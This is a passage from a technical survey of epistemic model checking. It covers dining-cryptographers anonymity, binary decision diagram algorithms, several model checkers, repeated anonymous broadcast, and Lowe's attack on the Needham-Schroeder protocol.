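The definitions of anonymity as ignorance all refer to runs other than the one that occurs, so a program that tests them has to handle every run at once. Van der Meyden and Su's *Symbolic Model Checking the Knowledge of the Dining Cryptographers* (2004) described how to do this with binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are compressed graphs for Boolean functions. Their algorithm handles the knowledge of one agent who has perfect recall and can count the steps (synchronous perfect recall). They demonstrated it on Chaum's protocol.

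Van der Meyden and Su argued that earlier approaches to model checking security protocols could not verify the dining cryptographers protocol, because its secrecy is information-theoretic, which means that no amount of computing power would help an observer. Unlike an encrypted message, which an eavesdropper could read with the key, the announcements at the dinner contain no name to decrypt. Kacprzak and colleagues note that checkers for security protocols typically test reachability. These checkers look for a run that reaches a forbidden state, such as one where an intruder holds a key. No state of the dinner is forbidden in this sense, because whether an observer can infer the payer depends on which other runs of the protocol are possible.

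This argument holds for reachability checkers but not for all earlier work. Schneider and Sidiropoulos had verified the dining cryptographers protocol with FDR eight years earlier, and their test takes other runs into account because it compares complete sets of traces. The 2004 algorithm instead evaluates the knowledge operator K directly, so it can check any requirement that can be expressed in its logic.

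That logic is narrow. It allows formulas of the form X^d φ, where X means "at the next step", d is a fixed number of steps, and the only knowledge operator in φ is K_i for one agent i. For the dinner, van der Meyden later used

X³(¬p0 → K_0(¬p1 ∧ ¬p2) ∨ (K_0(p1 ∨ p2) ∧ ¬K_0 p1 ∧ ¬K_0 p2))

The formula requires that if cryptographer 0 did not pay, then after three steps she either knows that neither of the others paid, or knows that one of them did but does not know which one. It covers both the protocol's purpose, which is to reveal whether one of the cryptographers paid, and the payer's anonymity.

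### From a dinner to a Boolean function

A BDD is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, with the questions in a fixed order and all duplicate parts merged. Kacprzak and colleagues give the example a ∧ (b ∨ c), whose truth table has eight rows. If we check a first and it is 0, the formula is false and we can stop. Otherwise we check b. If b is 1, the formula is true, and if b is 0, we check c, which gives the formula's value.

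A BDD can be much smaller than the truth table for the same function. The exclusive-or of n variables has a truth table with 2^n rows, but its BDD needs only 2n − 1 questions, because it only has to track whether the total so far is odd or even. Other functions compress badly, and a BDD's size can depend heavily on the order of the questions. Finding the best order is a hard problem, so programs rely on rules of thumb.

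Encoding the dinner with three cryptographers requires nine Boolean variables: p0, p1 and p2 for who paid, c01, c02 and c12 for the coins, and s0, s1 and s2 for the announcements. These variables have 512 possible combinations of values, most of which never occur.

Next we build a BDD for the combinations that occur. At most one of p0, p1 and p2 may be 1, and each announcement must satisfy its equation, such as s1 = p1 ⊕ c01 ⊕ c12. Joining these conditions with "and" gives a function R that is 1 for 32 of the 512 combinations, one for each run of the dinner.

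For an agent who remembers everything, the program has to build R one step at a time. In the version that Huang and van der Meyden describe, R(o0…om, s) is 1 if the agent could have made the observations o0 to om while the system arrived at state s. The next step is

R(o0…om+1, s) = ∃t (R(o0…om, t) ∧ t → s ∧ O(s) = om+1)

where t → s means that the system can move from t to s, and O(s) is what the agent observes in s. Each remembered observation needs its own variables, so memory makes the BDD larger. At the dinner nothing overwrites what cryptographer 0 has observed, and we can manage with the nine variables above.

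### Evaluating K

Cryptographer 0 cannot see p1, p2 or c12. She knows φ if φ is true for every setting of these three variables that fits what she does see:

K_0 φ = ∀p1 ∀p2 ∀c12 (R → φ)

Here ∀x f means "f with x set to 0, and f with x set to 1", which is an ordinary operation on BDDs.

When cryptographer 0 sees two heads and the announcements are "same, different, same", R requires that p1 ⊕ c12 = 1, that p2 ⊕ c12 = 0, and that p1 and p2 are not both 1. Six of the eight settings of (p1, p2, c12) violate R, so R → φ is true for them whatever φ is. The other two are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). p1 and p2 are each 1 in only one of these, so K_0 p1 and K_0 p2 are both false. But p1 ∨ p2 is true in both, so K_0(p1 ∨ p2) is true.

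The program doesn't work through the possible observations one by one like this. It performs the quantification once, on the whole BDD, and obtains a function of the variables that cryptographer 0 can see. If she did not pay, the results for the 24 runs that can occur are:

| Formula | Equivalent statement about what cryptographer 0 observes |
|---|---|
| K_0(¬p1 ∧ ¬p2) | s0 ⊕ s1 ⊕ s2 = 0 |
| K_0(p1 ∨ p2) | s0 ⊕ s1 ⊕ s2 = 1 |
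| K_0 p1 | never true |
| K_0 p2 | never true |

The formula no longer contains knowledge operators and concerns only whether the number of "different" announcements is odd or even. The number must be one or the other, so the full requirement is always true. The program confirms this by computing the BDD for "R is true and the requirement is false" and finding that it is the constant 0.

If c12 has two heads, we add the condition c12 = 0 to R. K_0 p1 is then equivalent to s1 ⊕ c01 = 1, so cryptographer 0 can identify cryptographer 1 as the payer by comparing 1's announcement with the coin they share. The final BDD now contains eight runs, one for each combination of the two possible payers and the four outcomes of the other two coins, and the program can return any of them as an error trace.

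### The tools

The 2004 paper came with partial results for up to 20 cryptographers but no tool, according to Kacprzak and colleagues. Its algorithm became part of MCK, the program by Gammie and van der Meyden. Other groups built checkers of their own, which differ mainly in what they count as an agent's local state:

| Tool | Local state | Input | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCK | the present observation, with or without the time, or all observations so far | a short program for each agent, with its observable variables marked | mainly BDDs |
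| MCMAS | the present local state, as the modeller declares it | each agent's local states, actions, protocol and rules for changing state | BDDs |
| VerICS | the present states of the automata that make up the agent | a network of communicating automata | a solver for Boolean satisfiability (SAT) |
| DEMO-S5 | given by links between worlds the agent cannot tell apart | a list of possible worlds, and announcements | explicit listing of the worlds |
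| SMCDEL | the present values of the variables the agent observes | variables, a Boolean law that they obey, and announcements | BDDs |

Raimondi and Lomuscio presented the algorithm behind MCMAS in *Verification of multiagent systems via ordered binary decision diagrams*. To evaluate K_i φ, it finds the states where φ is false, adds every reachable state that agent i cannot distinguish from one of them, and returns the remaining reachable states. The algorithm works for any number of agents and for a full branching-time language, including claims about what will always or eventually be true, whereas MCK's perfect-recall algorithms are much more restricted.

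DEMO-S5 and SMCDEL use dynamic epistemic logic instead of a clock. In this logic, [ψ]φ means that φ is true after a public announcement of ψ. SMCDEL handles an announcement by adding ψ to the Boolean law, which removes the states where ψ was false. *Symbolic Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, by van Benthem, van Eijck and colleagues, illustrates this with three children who can see each other's faces but not their own. Someone announces that at least one child is muddy. If p_i means that child i is muddy, child 1 observes p2 and p3, so K_1 p1 is ∀p1((p1 ∨ p2 ∨ p3) → p1). This simplifies to ¬(p2 ∨ p3), so she knows that she is muddy exactly when she sees two clean faces.

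SMCDEL handled this puzzle with 40 children in under a second, while DEMO-S5 soon became too slow. Van Benthem and colleagues also report checking the protocol with 50 cryptographers in under a second, though they left proper comparisons with other tools for later.

They also used the checker to search for protocols. In the Russian Cards problem, Anne and Bob hold three cards each and Crow holds one. Anne and Bob want to learn each other's cards through public announcements without Crow learning any of them. In one solution, Anne starts by announcing several possible hands, including her own. SMCDEL found the 102 safe lists of hands among 1,290 candidates in 1.6 seconds, and its results matched those a logician had worked out by hand.

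### Bounded search against complete search

Kacprzak and colleagues gave VerICS and MCMAS the same model of the protocol, a network of 3n + 1 automata for n cryptographers. VerICS uses bounded model checking. It runs a SAT solver to search for a counterexample within k steps, and increases k if there is none. If the formula is true, no counterexample exists, so VerICS has to continue to the maximum of 4n + 1 steps.

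Its times on a 2006 workstation depended heavily on the claim:

| Claim about cryptographer 1, who did not pay | Verdict | VerICS time |
|---|---|---|
| If the count is odd, she knows that another cryptographer paid | true | 268 seconds for 3 people, about 24 hours for 6 |
| If the count is odd, she knows which cryptographer paid | false | 86 seconds for 3 people, nearly 9 hours for 6 |
| She knows that another cryptographer paid, whatever the count | false | under 9 minutes for 1,000 people |

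The last claim fails after a single step, so it is easy to refute even with 1,000 cryptographers, but it has little to do with anonymity. The claim that she knows which cryptographer paid is much harder to refute, because a counterexample has to include other runs she cannot distinguish from the actual one. To refute it for n cryptographers, VerICS used n runs.

Even then, the refutation shows only that cryptographer 1 is sometimes ignorant, whereas anonymity requires that she always is. Kacprzak and colleagues used MCMAS to check this stronger requirement for three cryptographers, with a formula much like van der Meyden's.

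MCMAS spends nearly all its time building BDDs for the model and at most half a per cent on the formulas, so a difficult formula takes little longer to check than an easy one. MCMAS took 1 second for 3 cryptographers, 424 seconds for 6, 8,101 seconds for 8 and 991 seconds for 11. The time could fall between 8 and 11 because the size of a BDD does not simply follow the size of the problem.

Large state counts such as 10^36 reflect the encoding more than the difficulty of the protocol. The protocol has (n + 1) × 2^n possible runs for n cryptographers, so only 2,304 for eight. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, mention models of about 10^36 states for eight cryptographers. The network of automata used by Kacprzak and colleagues has about 2 × 10^16, also for eight. Their count includes every combination of local states and actions, even those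 that never occur, and their encoding is smaller mainly because it avoids storing the same information separately for every agent.

### Leaving out variables that cannot matter

MCK's algorithm for perfect recall slowed down quickly as the number of cryptographers grew. In van der Meyden's tests, it took 0.1 seconds for 3 cryptographers and 2,775 seconds for 12. He sped it up by using conditional independence, an idea from probability theory. If a variable is independent of who paid, given cryptographer 0's observations, its value cannot affect what she knows about the payer, and the program can discard it.

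The program finds such variables before it builds the main BDD:

1. It makes a copy of every variable for each moment of the run, and merges copies that must be equal. Who paid never changes, so the four copies of p1 become one.
2. It draws a link from each variable to every variable computed from it.
3. It also links any two variables that feed into the same result. For instance, p1 and c12 are independent at first, but anyone who knows c01 and hears s1 learns whether they are equal.
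4. Starting from the variables inside the K, it follows the links and stops whenever it reaches something the agent observes. It discards whatever it has not reached.

Cryptographer 0's own announcement is one of the variables the new method removes, because she could compute it from her coins and whether she paid. For three cryptographers, the unfolded program has 48 variables. The 2004 algorithm would build a BDD over 24 of them, and the new method needs only 9. The reduction preserves the formula's truth value, so the guarantee is unchanged.

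With this change, checking the protocol took 0.05 seconds instead of 2,775 for 12 cryptographers, and 9.69 seconds for 100. The gain was similar for the one-time pad, where Alice encrypts a message by combining it, bit by bit, with a secret random string. The program checked that an eavesdropper does not learn the first bit of the message. It detected that the other bits were irrelevant, so the final calculation was the same for every message length. For a 40-bit message, the time fell from 750 seconds to 0.07.

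Van der Meyden says he chose examples where he expected the method to work. It did less well on an oblivious transfer protocol, which lets Bob obtain one of Alice's two messages without her learning which. When the formula required that Bob not learn any bit of the other message, fewer variables were irrelevant. For messages of 18 to 20 bits, the new method took about twice as long as the old one. Protocols that repeat the dining cryptographers protocol over many rounds were harder still.

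### A cryptographer who may lie

Chaum's protocol assumes that everyone announces correctly. Kacprzak and colleagues relaxed this assumption by allowing cryptographer 1 to announce the opposite of what she should. They coloured the states where she lies red and all other states green.

An even number of "different" announcements then no longer proves that the NSA paid, so the ordinary claim that cryptographer n then knows that nobody at the table paid is false. They replaced K in this claim with an operator for what cryptographer n knows on the assumption that cryptographer 1 is behaving correctly. It works like K, but covers only the indistinguishable states in which cryptographer 1's part of the state is green. With this operator the claim is true. VerICS needed about 30 hours to confirm it for five people, and the MCMAS times above are for this model.

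The formula distinguishes between what follows from the announcements alone and what follows if cryptographer 1 is honest. It doesn't help anybody find out whether she lied. Colouring the states was easy because the protocol fixes what each cryptographer should say for every pair of coins, so the modeller could mark the states that break this rule.

### From possible to probable

Huang and colleagues extended the 2004 algorithm to formulas that combine probability with knowledge and time, which they believed no existing model checker could handle. They replaced BDDs with diagrams whose end points can carry any number instead of only 0 or 1. The new algorithm records the total probability of the runs in which the agent makes certain observations and arrives at state s, while the original records only whether such a run exists.

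To find Pr_0 p1 at the dinner, the program takes the settings of p1, p2 and c12 that fit what cryptographer 0 observes. It adds up the probabilities of those where p1 is 1 and divides by the total probability of all these settings. This sum over the hidden variables replaces K's requirement that φ be true for all their values.

The extension let researchers measure how much bias was possible before a requirement failed. With three cryptographers and equally likely payers, if a coin favours heads w to 1, an observer can assign probability w/(w + 1) to a particular person having paid. Huang and colleagues found that a bias of 2 to 1 broke an upper limit of 0.5 on this probability, 20 to 1 broke a limit of 0.95, and 200 to 1 broke a limit of 0.995. With fair coins, making one person 2, 20 or 200 times as likely to pay as each of the others broke the same limits.

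They also tested a case with four cryptographers and fair coins, in which one cryptographer was 19 times as likely to pay as any other. Conditional anonymity was the only one of the four probabilistic requirements they tested that held, because the bias existed before the protocol began.

Huang and colleagues checked the dining cryptographers protocol with and without probabilities, for three to six cryptographers. Checking took longer with probabilities, and the time seemed to grow exponentially in both versions but faster with probabilities. The extra time depended on the protocol. For oblivious transfer with messages of up to 35 bits, a model with more than 10^73 states, checking probabilities took only slightly longer than checking knowledge.

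### What a positive verdict covers

Each successful check proves the result for only one number of cryptographers, whereas Chaum's 1988 proof covers any number of people and any arrangement of shared coins. The checkers therefore confirmed what was already proved about the original protocol, which made it a good test case. They are more useful for variants that nobody has analysed by hand.

The result also depends on the exact formula checked. For 50 cryptographers, van Benthem and colleagues required that cryptographer 1 not know that any particular person paid. This is only minimal anonymity, which would hold even if cryptographer 1 had narrowed 49 suspects down to two. The script that van der Meyden printed for three cryptographers requires cryptographer 0 to consider each of the others a possible payer, which becomes a much stronger condition as the number of cryptographers grows. But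 the script omits the requirement of knowing that somebody paid, so a dinner at which everyone stayed silent would pass.

The choice of local state matters even more. In the model Lomuscio and Penczek describe, a cryptographer's local state records whether her two coins match, whether she paid, and whether the number of "different" announcements was odd or even. It does not record who said what, although everyone at the table hears this. If all three coins had two heads, only the payer would say "different", and the whole table would know who paid. The anonymity formula would still be true in this model, because a cryptographer who did not pay has the same local state whichever of the others paid.

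The automata of Kacprzak and colleagues have the same weakness. Each cryptographer observes her own coins and a shared counter that ends in the state "even" or "odd", and her knowledge depends only on the current state. The paper's finding that the protocol is anonymous is correct, but the check would have given the same answer for a protocol with no anonymity, so it only weakly supports the results obtained with other encodings. In van der Meyden's program, cryptographer 0 observes each announcement separately, and the formula is false with the two-headed coins.

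## 2010: checking repeated anonymous broadcast

One run of the dining cryptographers protocol transmits one anonymous bit, and only if at most one person has something to send. Chaum's 1988 paper sketched how several people could send longer messages by repeating the protocol. His proof shows that each round is anonymous. The whole sequence might not be, because what people do in later rounds depends on earlier results. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden examined such a sequence with MCK in 2010. They confirmed that senders stay anonymous and found that participants sometimes learn more, and sometimes less, than earlier descriptions of the protocol suggest.

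### Reserving a slot, then sending

Each round works like the dinner. Everyone learns only the exclusive-or of the participants' bits, so two 1s cancel. Chaum therefore suggested splitting the rounds into two blocks. Anyone who wants to send a message picks a random round in the first block and contributes a 1 there, which reserves a slot in the second block. She then sends her message in that slot.

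In *Herbivore*, Goel, Robson and colleagues turned this scheme into a working system for the internet. It divides participants into groups called cliques, each with at least 64 members, and every two members of a clique share a secret that generates their coin tosses. The system assigns newcomers to cliques at random, so an attacker who controls 90 per cent of all participants has only about a 1.5 in a million chance of controlling all 127 other members of a user's 128-member clique.

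Two or more participants may still pick the same slot. Goel and colleagues say that if an even number pick it, the collision is evident in the reservation phase, and if an odd number do, the collision occurs in the transmission phase. This can be read as a claim that participants always detect a collision, and Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden test that claim with the model checker.

Their model has three agents, three slots and one-bit messages, so it runs for six rounds. Each agent starts with a message bit and a slot request, which is 1, 2 or 3, or 0 if she does not want to send. The results of the reservation rounds are r1, r2 and r3, and the results of the transmission rounds are t1, t2 and t3. For example, r2 is 1 if an odd number of agents requested slot 2. There are 512 combinations of requests and messages and 18 coin tosses, which gives 2^27 runs, or about 134 million. The agents have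 perfect recall.

### A program whose tests mention knowledge

Chaum wrote that a participant who notices a collision may wait and try again later, but he did not say exactly how she would notice. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden wrote the instruction in terms of knowledge. In the transmission round for slot s, agent i follows the rule

if i requested slot s and ¬K_i conflict(s), contribute the message; otherwise contribute 0

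where conflict(s) means that at least two agents requested slot s. A program with tests like this is called a knowledge-based program.

No computer can run such a program directly, because its definition is circular. What the agents know depends on which runs are possible, the possible runs depend on what the agents do, and what they do depends on what they know. So researchers treat a knowledge-based program as a specification. An ordinary program implements the specification if it replaces each knowledge test with a condition on what the agent has observed, and that condition agrees with the test in every run of the ordinary program.

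Some knowledge-based programs have no implementation, and others have more than one. The rule "press the button if you know that you will never press it" has none. An agent who never presses the button would know this, so she should press it. But if she does press it, she cannot know that she never will, so she should not. The rule "press the button if you know that you will press it" has two implementations, since always pressing and never pressing are both consistent with it. The broadcast program avoids both problems because its tests concern only the present and its agents always know the time. What they know at one step depends only on earlier actions, so we can work out the test results one step at a time, and the program has exactly one implementation.

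To find the implementation, the user introduces a variable v for each test K_i φ and guesses how to compute v from agent i's observations. The model checker then checks that

v ⇔ K_i φ

is true in every run at the moment when the program uses the test. If it is not, the error trace shows a run where v and K_i φ differ, and the user improves the guess. When v has missed a case in which the agent knows φ, the user can always add the exact observations from the trace as a special case. Finding a simple condition that covers all similar runs takes more thought.

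*Epistemic Model Checking of Atomic Commitment Protocols with Byzantine Failures* (2017) applies the same procedure to protocols for committing or aborting a transaction. Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, automated the guessing for programs of fixed length. Under perfect recall, their tool took about 21 minutes on the muddy children puzzle with 10 children. For a program in which three agents keep track of a leader, it took more than seven hours for runs of eight steps and did not finish within ten hours for nine.

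### Collisions that go unnoticed

The obvious sign of a conflict is a failed reservation. If agent 1 requested slot 2 and r2 is 0, then an even number of agents, including her, requested it, so exactly one other agent did too. The model checker confirmed that just before transmission in a slot, an agent can know of a conflict there only through a failed reservation. The test ¬K_i conflict(s) can therefore become "i did not request slot s, or the reservation result for s was 1".

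Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden then checked whether every agent knows about every conflict by the end of the protocol, and found that this is not always so. In the counterexample, all three agents request slot 2 with the message 1. The reservation results are 0, 1, 0, and so are the transmission results, because three 1s combine to give 1. Agent 1 would have seen the same results if she alone had requested slot 2. The separate announcements don't help her either, because they would also have been the same if the coin that agents 2 and 3 share had landed the other way, as at the dinner.

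This run also refutes the weaker claim that agents notice the conflicts they are involved in. In every three-way collision, at least one sender fails to notice. A sender notices the collision if the result differs from the bit she sent. With the messages 1, 1, 0, the result is 0, so the two who sent 1 notice, but the one who sent 0 hears what she would have heard if she had sent alone. All three could notice only if the result differed from all three bits. The bits would then have to be equal, but three equal bits produce that same bit as the result.

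Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden acknowledge that it is unclear whether Goel and colleagues meant that participants detect every collision. Herbivore sends packets much longer than one bit, each with a checksum. In a three-way collision, a sender misses the collision only if the other two sent identical packets, and the checksum lets everyone else detect most corrupted packets. But three identical packets combine into one intact packet with a valid checksum, so nobody notices. Chaum had already pointed out that an odd number of identical messages can collide undetected, so the counterexample corrects a loose description of a known weakness.

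### Three guesses at one condition

An agent who does not know of a conflict may still be far from knowing that there is none. A receiver would like to know that exactly one agent requested slot s, because she can then take the transmission result as that agent's message. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden needed three guesses to find out when an agent knows this:

| Guess | Condition on what agent i has observed | Counterexample |
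|---|---|---|
| 1 | the reservation result for s is 1, and so is the result for another slot | agents 1 and 3 request slot 3, and agent 2 requests slot 1 |
| 2 | guess 1, or the result for s is 1 and i requested a different slot whose result is 0 | agent 3 requests s, and agents 1 and 2 request nothing |
| 3 | guess 2, or the result for s is 1 and i did not request s | none |

The first guess comes from counting requests. If two slots both show 1, each has an odd number of requests, and with three agents that number must be one. In the first counterexample, the reservation results are 1, 0, 0. Agent 1 requested slot 3, which shows 0, so exactly one other agent must have requested it too. Only the remaining agent could have requested slot 1, so agent 1 knows that slot 1 is free of conflict even though only one slot shows 1.

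In the second counterexample, agent 1 has requested nothing. She knows at most two agents could be on slot s, and the result shows that the number is odd, so it must be one. The same reasoning works whenever she is not on slot s herself, which is why the third guess succeeds and the addition in the second guess is redundant. The final condition is that slot s shows 1 and either agent i did not request slot s or another slot also shows 1.

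A lone sender never satisfies this condition for her own slot. Her slot shows 1 and the others show 0, which is also what she would see if all three agents had requested her slot, so she cannot be certain her message arrived even though nobody interfered with it. If every request and message is equally likely, the chance that she has missed a three-way collision is one in seven.

Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden's program lets an agent send if she does not know of a conflict (¬K_i conflict). They also describe a cautious version in which she sends only if she knows there is no conflict (K_i ¬conflict). The position of the negation matters because, with three agents, a lone sender following the cautious version would never send anything.

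### What a collision reveals

An agent has received a 1 in slot s if she knows that another agent who requested s has the message 1. The model checker found a counterexample to the natural guess that this happens when she did not request s and the reservation and transmission results are both 1. In the counterexample, all three agents request slot 1 and their messages are 1, 1 and 0.

The transmission result is 0, and agent 1 sent a 1. She concludes that there was a three-way collision and that the other two bits combine to give 1. So exactly one of the other agents sent a 1, and agent 1 has received both a 1 and a 0 without knowing who sent which. (The published explanation says that two 0s from the others would have given the result 0, but with agent 1's own 1 they would have given 1.)

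The corrected condition adds a second case, in which agent 1 requested slot s, the reservation result for s was 1, and the transmission result differs from agent 1's message. The equivalence then holds. In a collision, two of the three senders learn that the other two senders' bits differ, even though the transmission appears to have failed.

### Choosing the anonymity formula

Since agents can extract this much from the results, anonymity needs a check of its own. The first formula that Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden considered requires that no agent ever know another agent's message. This is too strong. If all three agents successfully send a 1 in separate slots, everyone knows that everyone else's message is 1, although nobody has learned who used which slot. Write m_j for agent j's message. The formula they settled on is, for every agent i,

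K_i(m_j = 0 for every j ≠ i) ∨ K_i(m_j = 1 for every j ≠ i) ∨ (for every j ≠ i, i does not know m_j)

So agent i may know another agent's message only if she knows that all the other agents have the same message. Model checking showed that this formula is true at the end of every run.

We can also see why by hand. Suppose we take any run that agent 1 considers possible and exchange agent 2's request and message with agent 3's. The round results stay the same, since an exclusive-or does not depend on who contributed which bit. In rounds where 2 and 3 contributed different bits, turning over the coin they share keeps their announcements the same. Agent 1 therefore also considers the exchanged run possible. If she knows that agent 2's message is 1, it must be 1 in both runs, so agent 3's message is 1 in the original run. This applies to every run she considers possible, so she also knows that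 agent 3's message is 1.

The same argument shows that agent 1 cannot link a slot request to agent 2 rather than agent 3. The formula does not require this, because it mentions only messages. A protocol that revealed who had requested a slot but never transmitted anything would pass the check.

### Replacing the coins with a trusted party

With 134 million runs for three agents, these checks were close to the limit of what MCK could handle. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden (2010), in *Abstraction for Epistemic Model Checking of Dining Cryptographers-based Protocols*, proved that the coins can be left out of the model. In their simplified round, each agent privately sends her bit to a trusted third party, who announces the exclusive-or of all the bits. Replacing every round with this one preserves the truth of every knowledge formula about the agents' own variables and the round results. The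 result covers formulas such as "agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows φ", but not formulas about the coins or the separate announcements.

The proof matches each run of the real protocol with the simplified run that has the same requests and messages, whatever the coins. It then shows that an agent's uncertainty corresponds in both directions:

1. If agent i cannot distinguish two real runs, the announcements are the same in both, and so are the round results. She cannot distinguish the two simplified runs either.
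2. If agent i cannot distinguish two simplified runs, the round results are the same in both. For any coins in the first real run, we can choose coins for the second that agree with every coin i sees and produce the same announcements. She cannot distinguish the two real runs either.

The second step generalises the dinner argument, in which we turned over a single coin. It requires that the other agents remain connected by shared coins when we remove agent i, a condition the printed lemma omits. Suppose there are three agents, and agents 1 and 3 share no coin. Agent 2 then sees every coin and can work out both of the other contributions, whereas the trusted party would tell her only their exclusive-or. The condition holds in any ring of three or more agents, and in Herbivore, where every two members of a clique share a secret.

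For three agents, the simplification reduces the 134 million runs to 512. These are the times for checking the anonymity formula on the finished program:

| Agents | With coins | With the trusted party |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,400 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 252 seconds |
| 5 | ran out of memory | 1,998 seconds |

The theorem also narrows the search for an implementation, because the coins cannot affect what an agent knows about requests and messages. A guess only needs to mention the agent's own request and message, and the round results.

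With four and five agents, Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden found that an agent can learn about other people's slots from a collision on her own. Suppose there are five agents and five slots, two slots show 1, and agent 1 discovers during transmission that her slot, one of the two, has a collision. At least three agents must be on her slot and at least one on the other slot that shows 1, which leaves at most one agent. If that agent had requested any slot, that slot's result would be different, so agent 1 knows that every other slot is free of conflict. The model checker confirmed their general condition for three, four and five agents. They conjecture, but did not prove, that it holds for any number of agents.

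### The same bits under different assumptions

Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden are specialists, and they had written the model themselves. Each agent in it had only a request, a message and six public results to reason from. They still guessed wrong twice about conflict-free slots and once about received bits. Each time, v was false in some run where the agent knew the fact. This kind of error is dangerous when the fact should stay secret, because the agent can work out something that no variable in the program records.

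As with the filmed dinner, the same events can also support different conclusions in different systems. Suppose agent 1 has requested slot 2 and sent a 1, and the results in both blocks are 0, 1, 0. What she can conclude depends on what everyone knew in advance:

| Known in advance | What agent 1 can conclude |
|---|---|
| any number of agents may want to send | either she has slot 2 to herself, or all three agents requested it |
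| exactly one agent wants to send | she has slot 2 to herself, and the others have received her bit |
| all three want to send, as in a referendum | the other two chose the same slot as each other, so there is a conflict somewhere, possibly on slot 2 |

Checking that v is equivalent to K_i φ therefore requires the full set of runs. A protocol's program supplies that set. If v were instead a variable identified by a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a neural network's internal activations, the set of runs would have to come from somewhere else.

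## 2008 to 2016: key secrecy against an active attacker

An eavesdropper on the dining cryptographers only listens, but key-exchange protocols on a real network must also withstand attackers who interfere with messages. Dolev and Yao described the standard model of such an attacker in 1983. A Dolev-Yao attacker controls the network. It can read, block, redirect and replay any message and send new ones in anybody's name, but it can decrypt only with keys it holds. It usually has a name and keys of its own, and honest participants may choose to talk to it.

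### The Needham-Schroeder protocol and Lowe's attack

Needham and Schroeder published their public-key protocol in 1978. Each participant has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a private key, which only the owner can use to decrypt. Write {X}pk(B) for X encrypted with B's public key. A and B each create a nonce, Na and Nb, and exchange three messages:

1. A → B: {A, Na}pk(B)
2. B → A: {Na, Nb}pk(A)
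3. A → B: {Nb}pk(B)

Only B can open message 1, so when Na comes back, A concludes that B is present. Only A can open message 2, so when Nb comes back, B concludes the same about A. Both nonces should then be secrets that A and B share and can use to make a key.

Lowe published an attack on the protocol in 1995. Lomuscio and Penczek (2008), in *LDYIS*, set it out as two overlapping sessions. A starts a session with the intruder I, whom A has no reason to distrust, and I uses A's messages to pose as A in a session with B:

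1. A sends I the message {A, Na}pk(I). I decrypts it and now has Na.
2. I sends B the message {A, Na}pk(B), pretending to be A.
3. B answers A with {Na, Nb}pk(A). I intercepts this but cannot open it.
4. I passes the unopened message to A as its own reply. A finds Na in it and accepts it.
5. A sends I the message {Nb}pk(I), as the protocol requires. I now has Nb.
6. I sends B the message {Nb}pk(B). B concludes that it has been talking to A.

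I never breaks any encryption, and A and B both follow the rules. I succeeds because A decrypts Nb for I. The usual repair adds B's name to message 2. In step 4, A would then find B's name where it expects I's and stop.

This is the attack that the BAN analysis missed by assuming honest participants.

### Having a key, knowing its value and knowing who has it

Three claims about a key are easy to confuse:

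| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| The attacker possesses the key k | I has k |
| The attacker knows that the key's value is v | K_I (k = v) |
| A knows that B holds the key | K_A (B has k) |

The attacker possesses whatever it can compute from the messages it has collected. In *Deciding knowledge properties of security protocols*, Ramanujam and Suresh define what it can compute with rules for taking messages apart and putting them together. For example, anyone who has {t}k and the key that decrypts it also has t.

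An agent can have a string without knowing that it is the secret. Suppose A sends B an encrypted vote, which is either "yes" or "no". The attacker I has both words from the start, so ¬(I has "yes") is false whether or not the vote is secret. The vote's secrecy has to be stated as a claim about knowledge, namely that K_I (vote = yes) and K_I (vote = no) are both false.

An agent can also know a value, in the technical sense of K, without having it. Under K, an agent knows everything that follows from its information, and in a system such as RSA, the public key determines the private key. An attacker who sees the public key therefore "knows" the private key, even if computing it would take far too long to be practical. For keys, possession is usually the more useful test.

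K_A (B has k), the statement that A knows B has k, concerns an honest party. It can be false even when B has the key, as in Kerberos without the optional final reply.

For the responder B, Ramanujam and Suresh's weak and strong secrecy requirements are, in essence,

G(sent(B, A, Nb) ∧ honest(A) → ¬(I has Nb))
G(sent(B, A, Nb) → K_B (honest(A) → ¬(I has Nb)))

where honest(A) means that A is not the intruder. Lowe's attack violates the weak requirement, because A is honest and I ends up with Nb. The strong requirement fails even in a session that nobody attacks. B receives and sends the same messages as it would during an attack, so it cannot tell the two cases apart. As long as the attack is possible, B never knows that its secret is safe. A is better off, and Ramanujam and Suresh argue informally that the protocol does give the initiator secrecy and authentication.

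Lomuscio and Penczek used a similar formula to show how a model checker could find the attack, and worked through the example by hand. Their formula requires both A and B to know that the intruder does not have Nb, once they have each other's nonces and have exchanged the last message. But the printed formula applies only if A has sent Nb encrypted with B's key. In the attack, A encrypts it with the intruder's key, so we have to drop this condition before the run counts as a counterexample.

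### From a protocol description to a model

Earlier researchers had encoded each protocol for a model checker by hand. In 2009, Boureanu, Cohen and Lomuscio automated this step in *Automatic Verification of Temporal-Epistemic Properties of Cryptographic Protocols*. Their compiler, PD2IS, reads a protocol written in CAPSL, a widely used description language, and produces input for the model checker MCMAS. *Compilation Method for the Verification of Temporal-Epistemic Properties of Cryptographic Protocols* presents the same kind of compiler, called PC2IS, and emphasises that it shrinks the set of states automatically.

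The user sets a limit on the size of the scenarios. A scenario might have Alice in role A, Bob in role B and, in a separate session, Alice in role B. Each of these three becomes an agent. Its local state consists of a step counter and a view, which lists the values the agent has for the protocol's variables. Before message 2 arrives, Alice's view in role A might be:

| Variable | Value |
|---|---|
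| A | alice |
| B | bob |
| A's key | Alice's private key |
| B's key | Bob's public key |
| Na | r1 |
| Nb | not yet assigned |

If {r1, r2}pk(alice) arrives, the agent checks that r1 matches its own Na, sets Nb to r2 and moves on to the next step. If r1 does not match, the agent ignores the message.

The Dolev-Yao attacker becomes the environment, which in an interpreted system is everything outside the ordinary agents. Its local state contains a history of the actions it has observed and a set of data. When an honest agent sends a message, the environment intercepts it and adds to the set everything it can now obtain by decrypting, splitting, joining and encrypting. This process always finishes because the model limits the length of messages. The environment may then send any message in the set to anyone.

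The compiler also turns the protocol's goals into formulas. CAPSL's atomic goals state that two parties agree on some values, that a party holds a value, or that a value is secret. An atomic goal can follow any number of phrases such as "A knows that". The goal "B knows that A holds Na" becomes, for every agent i in role B,

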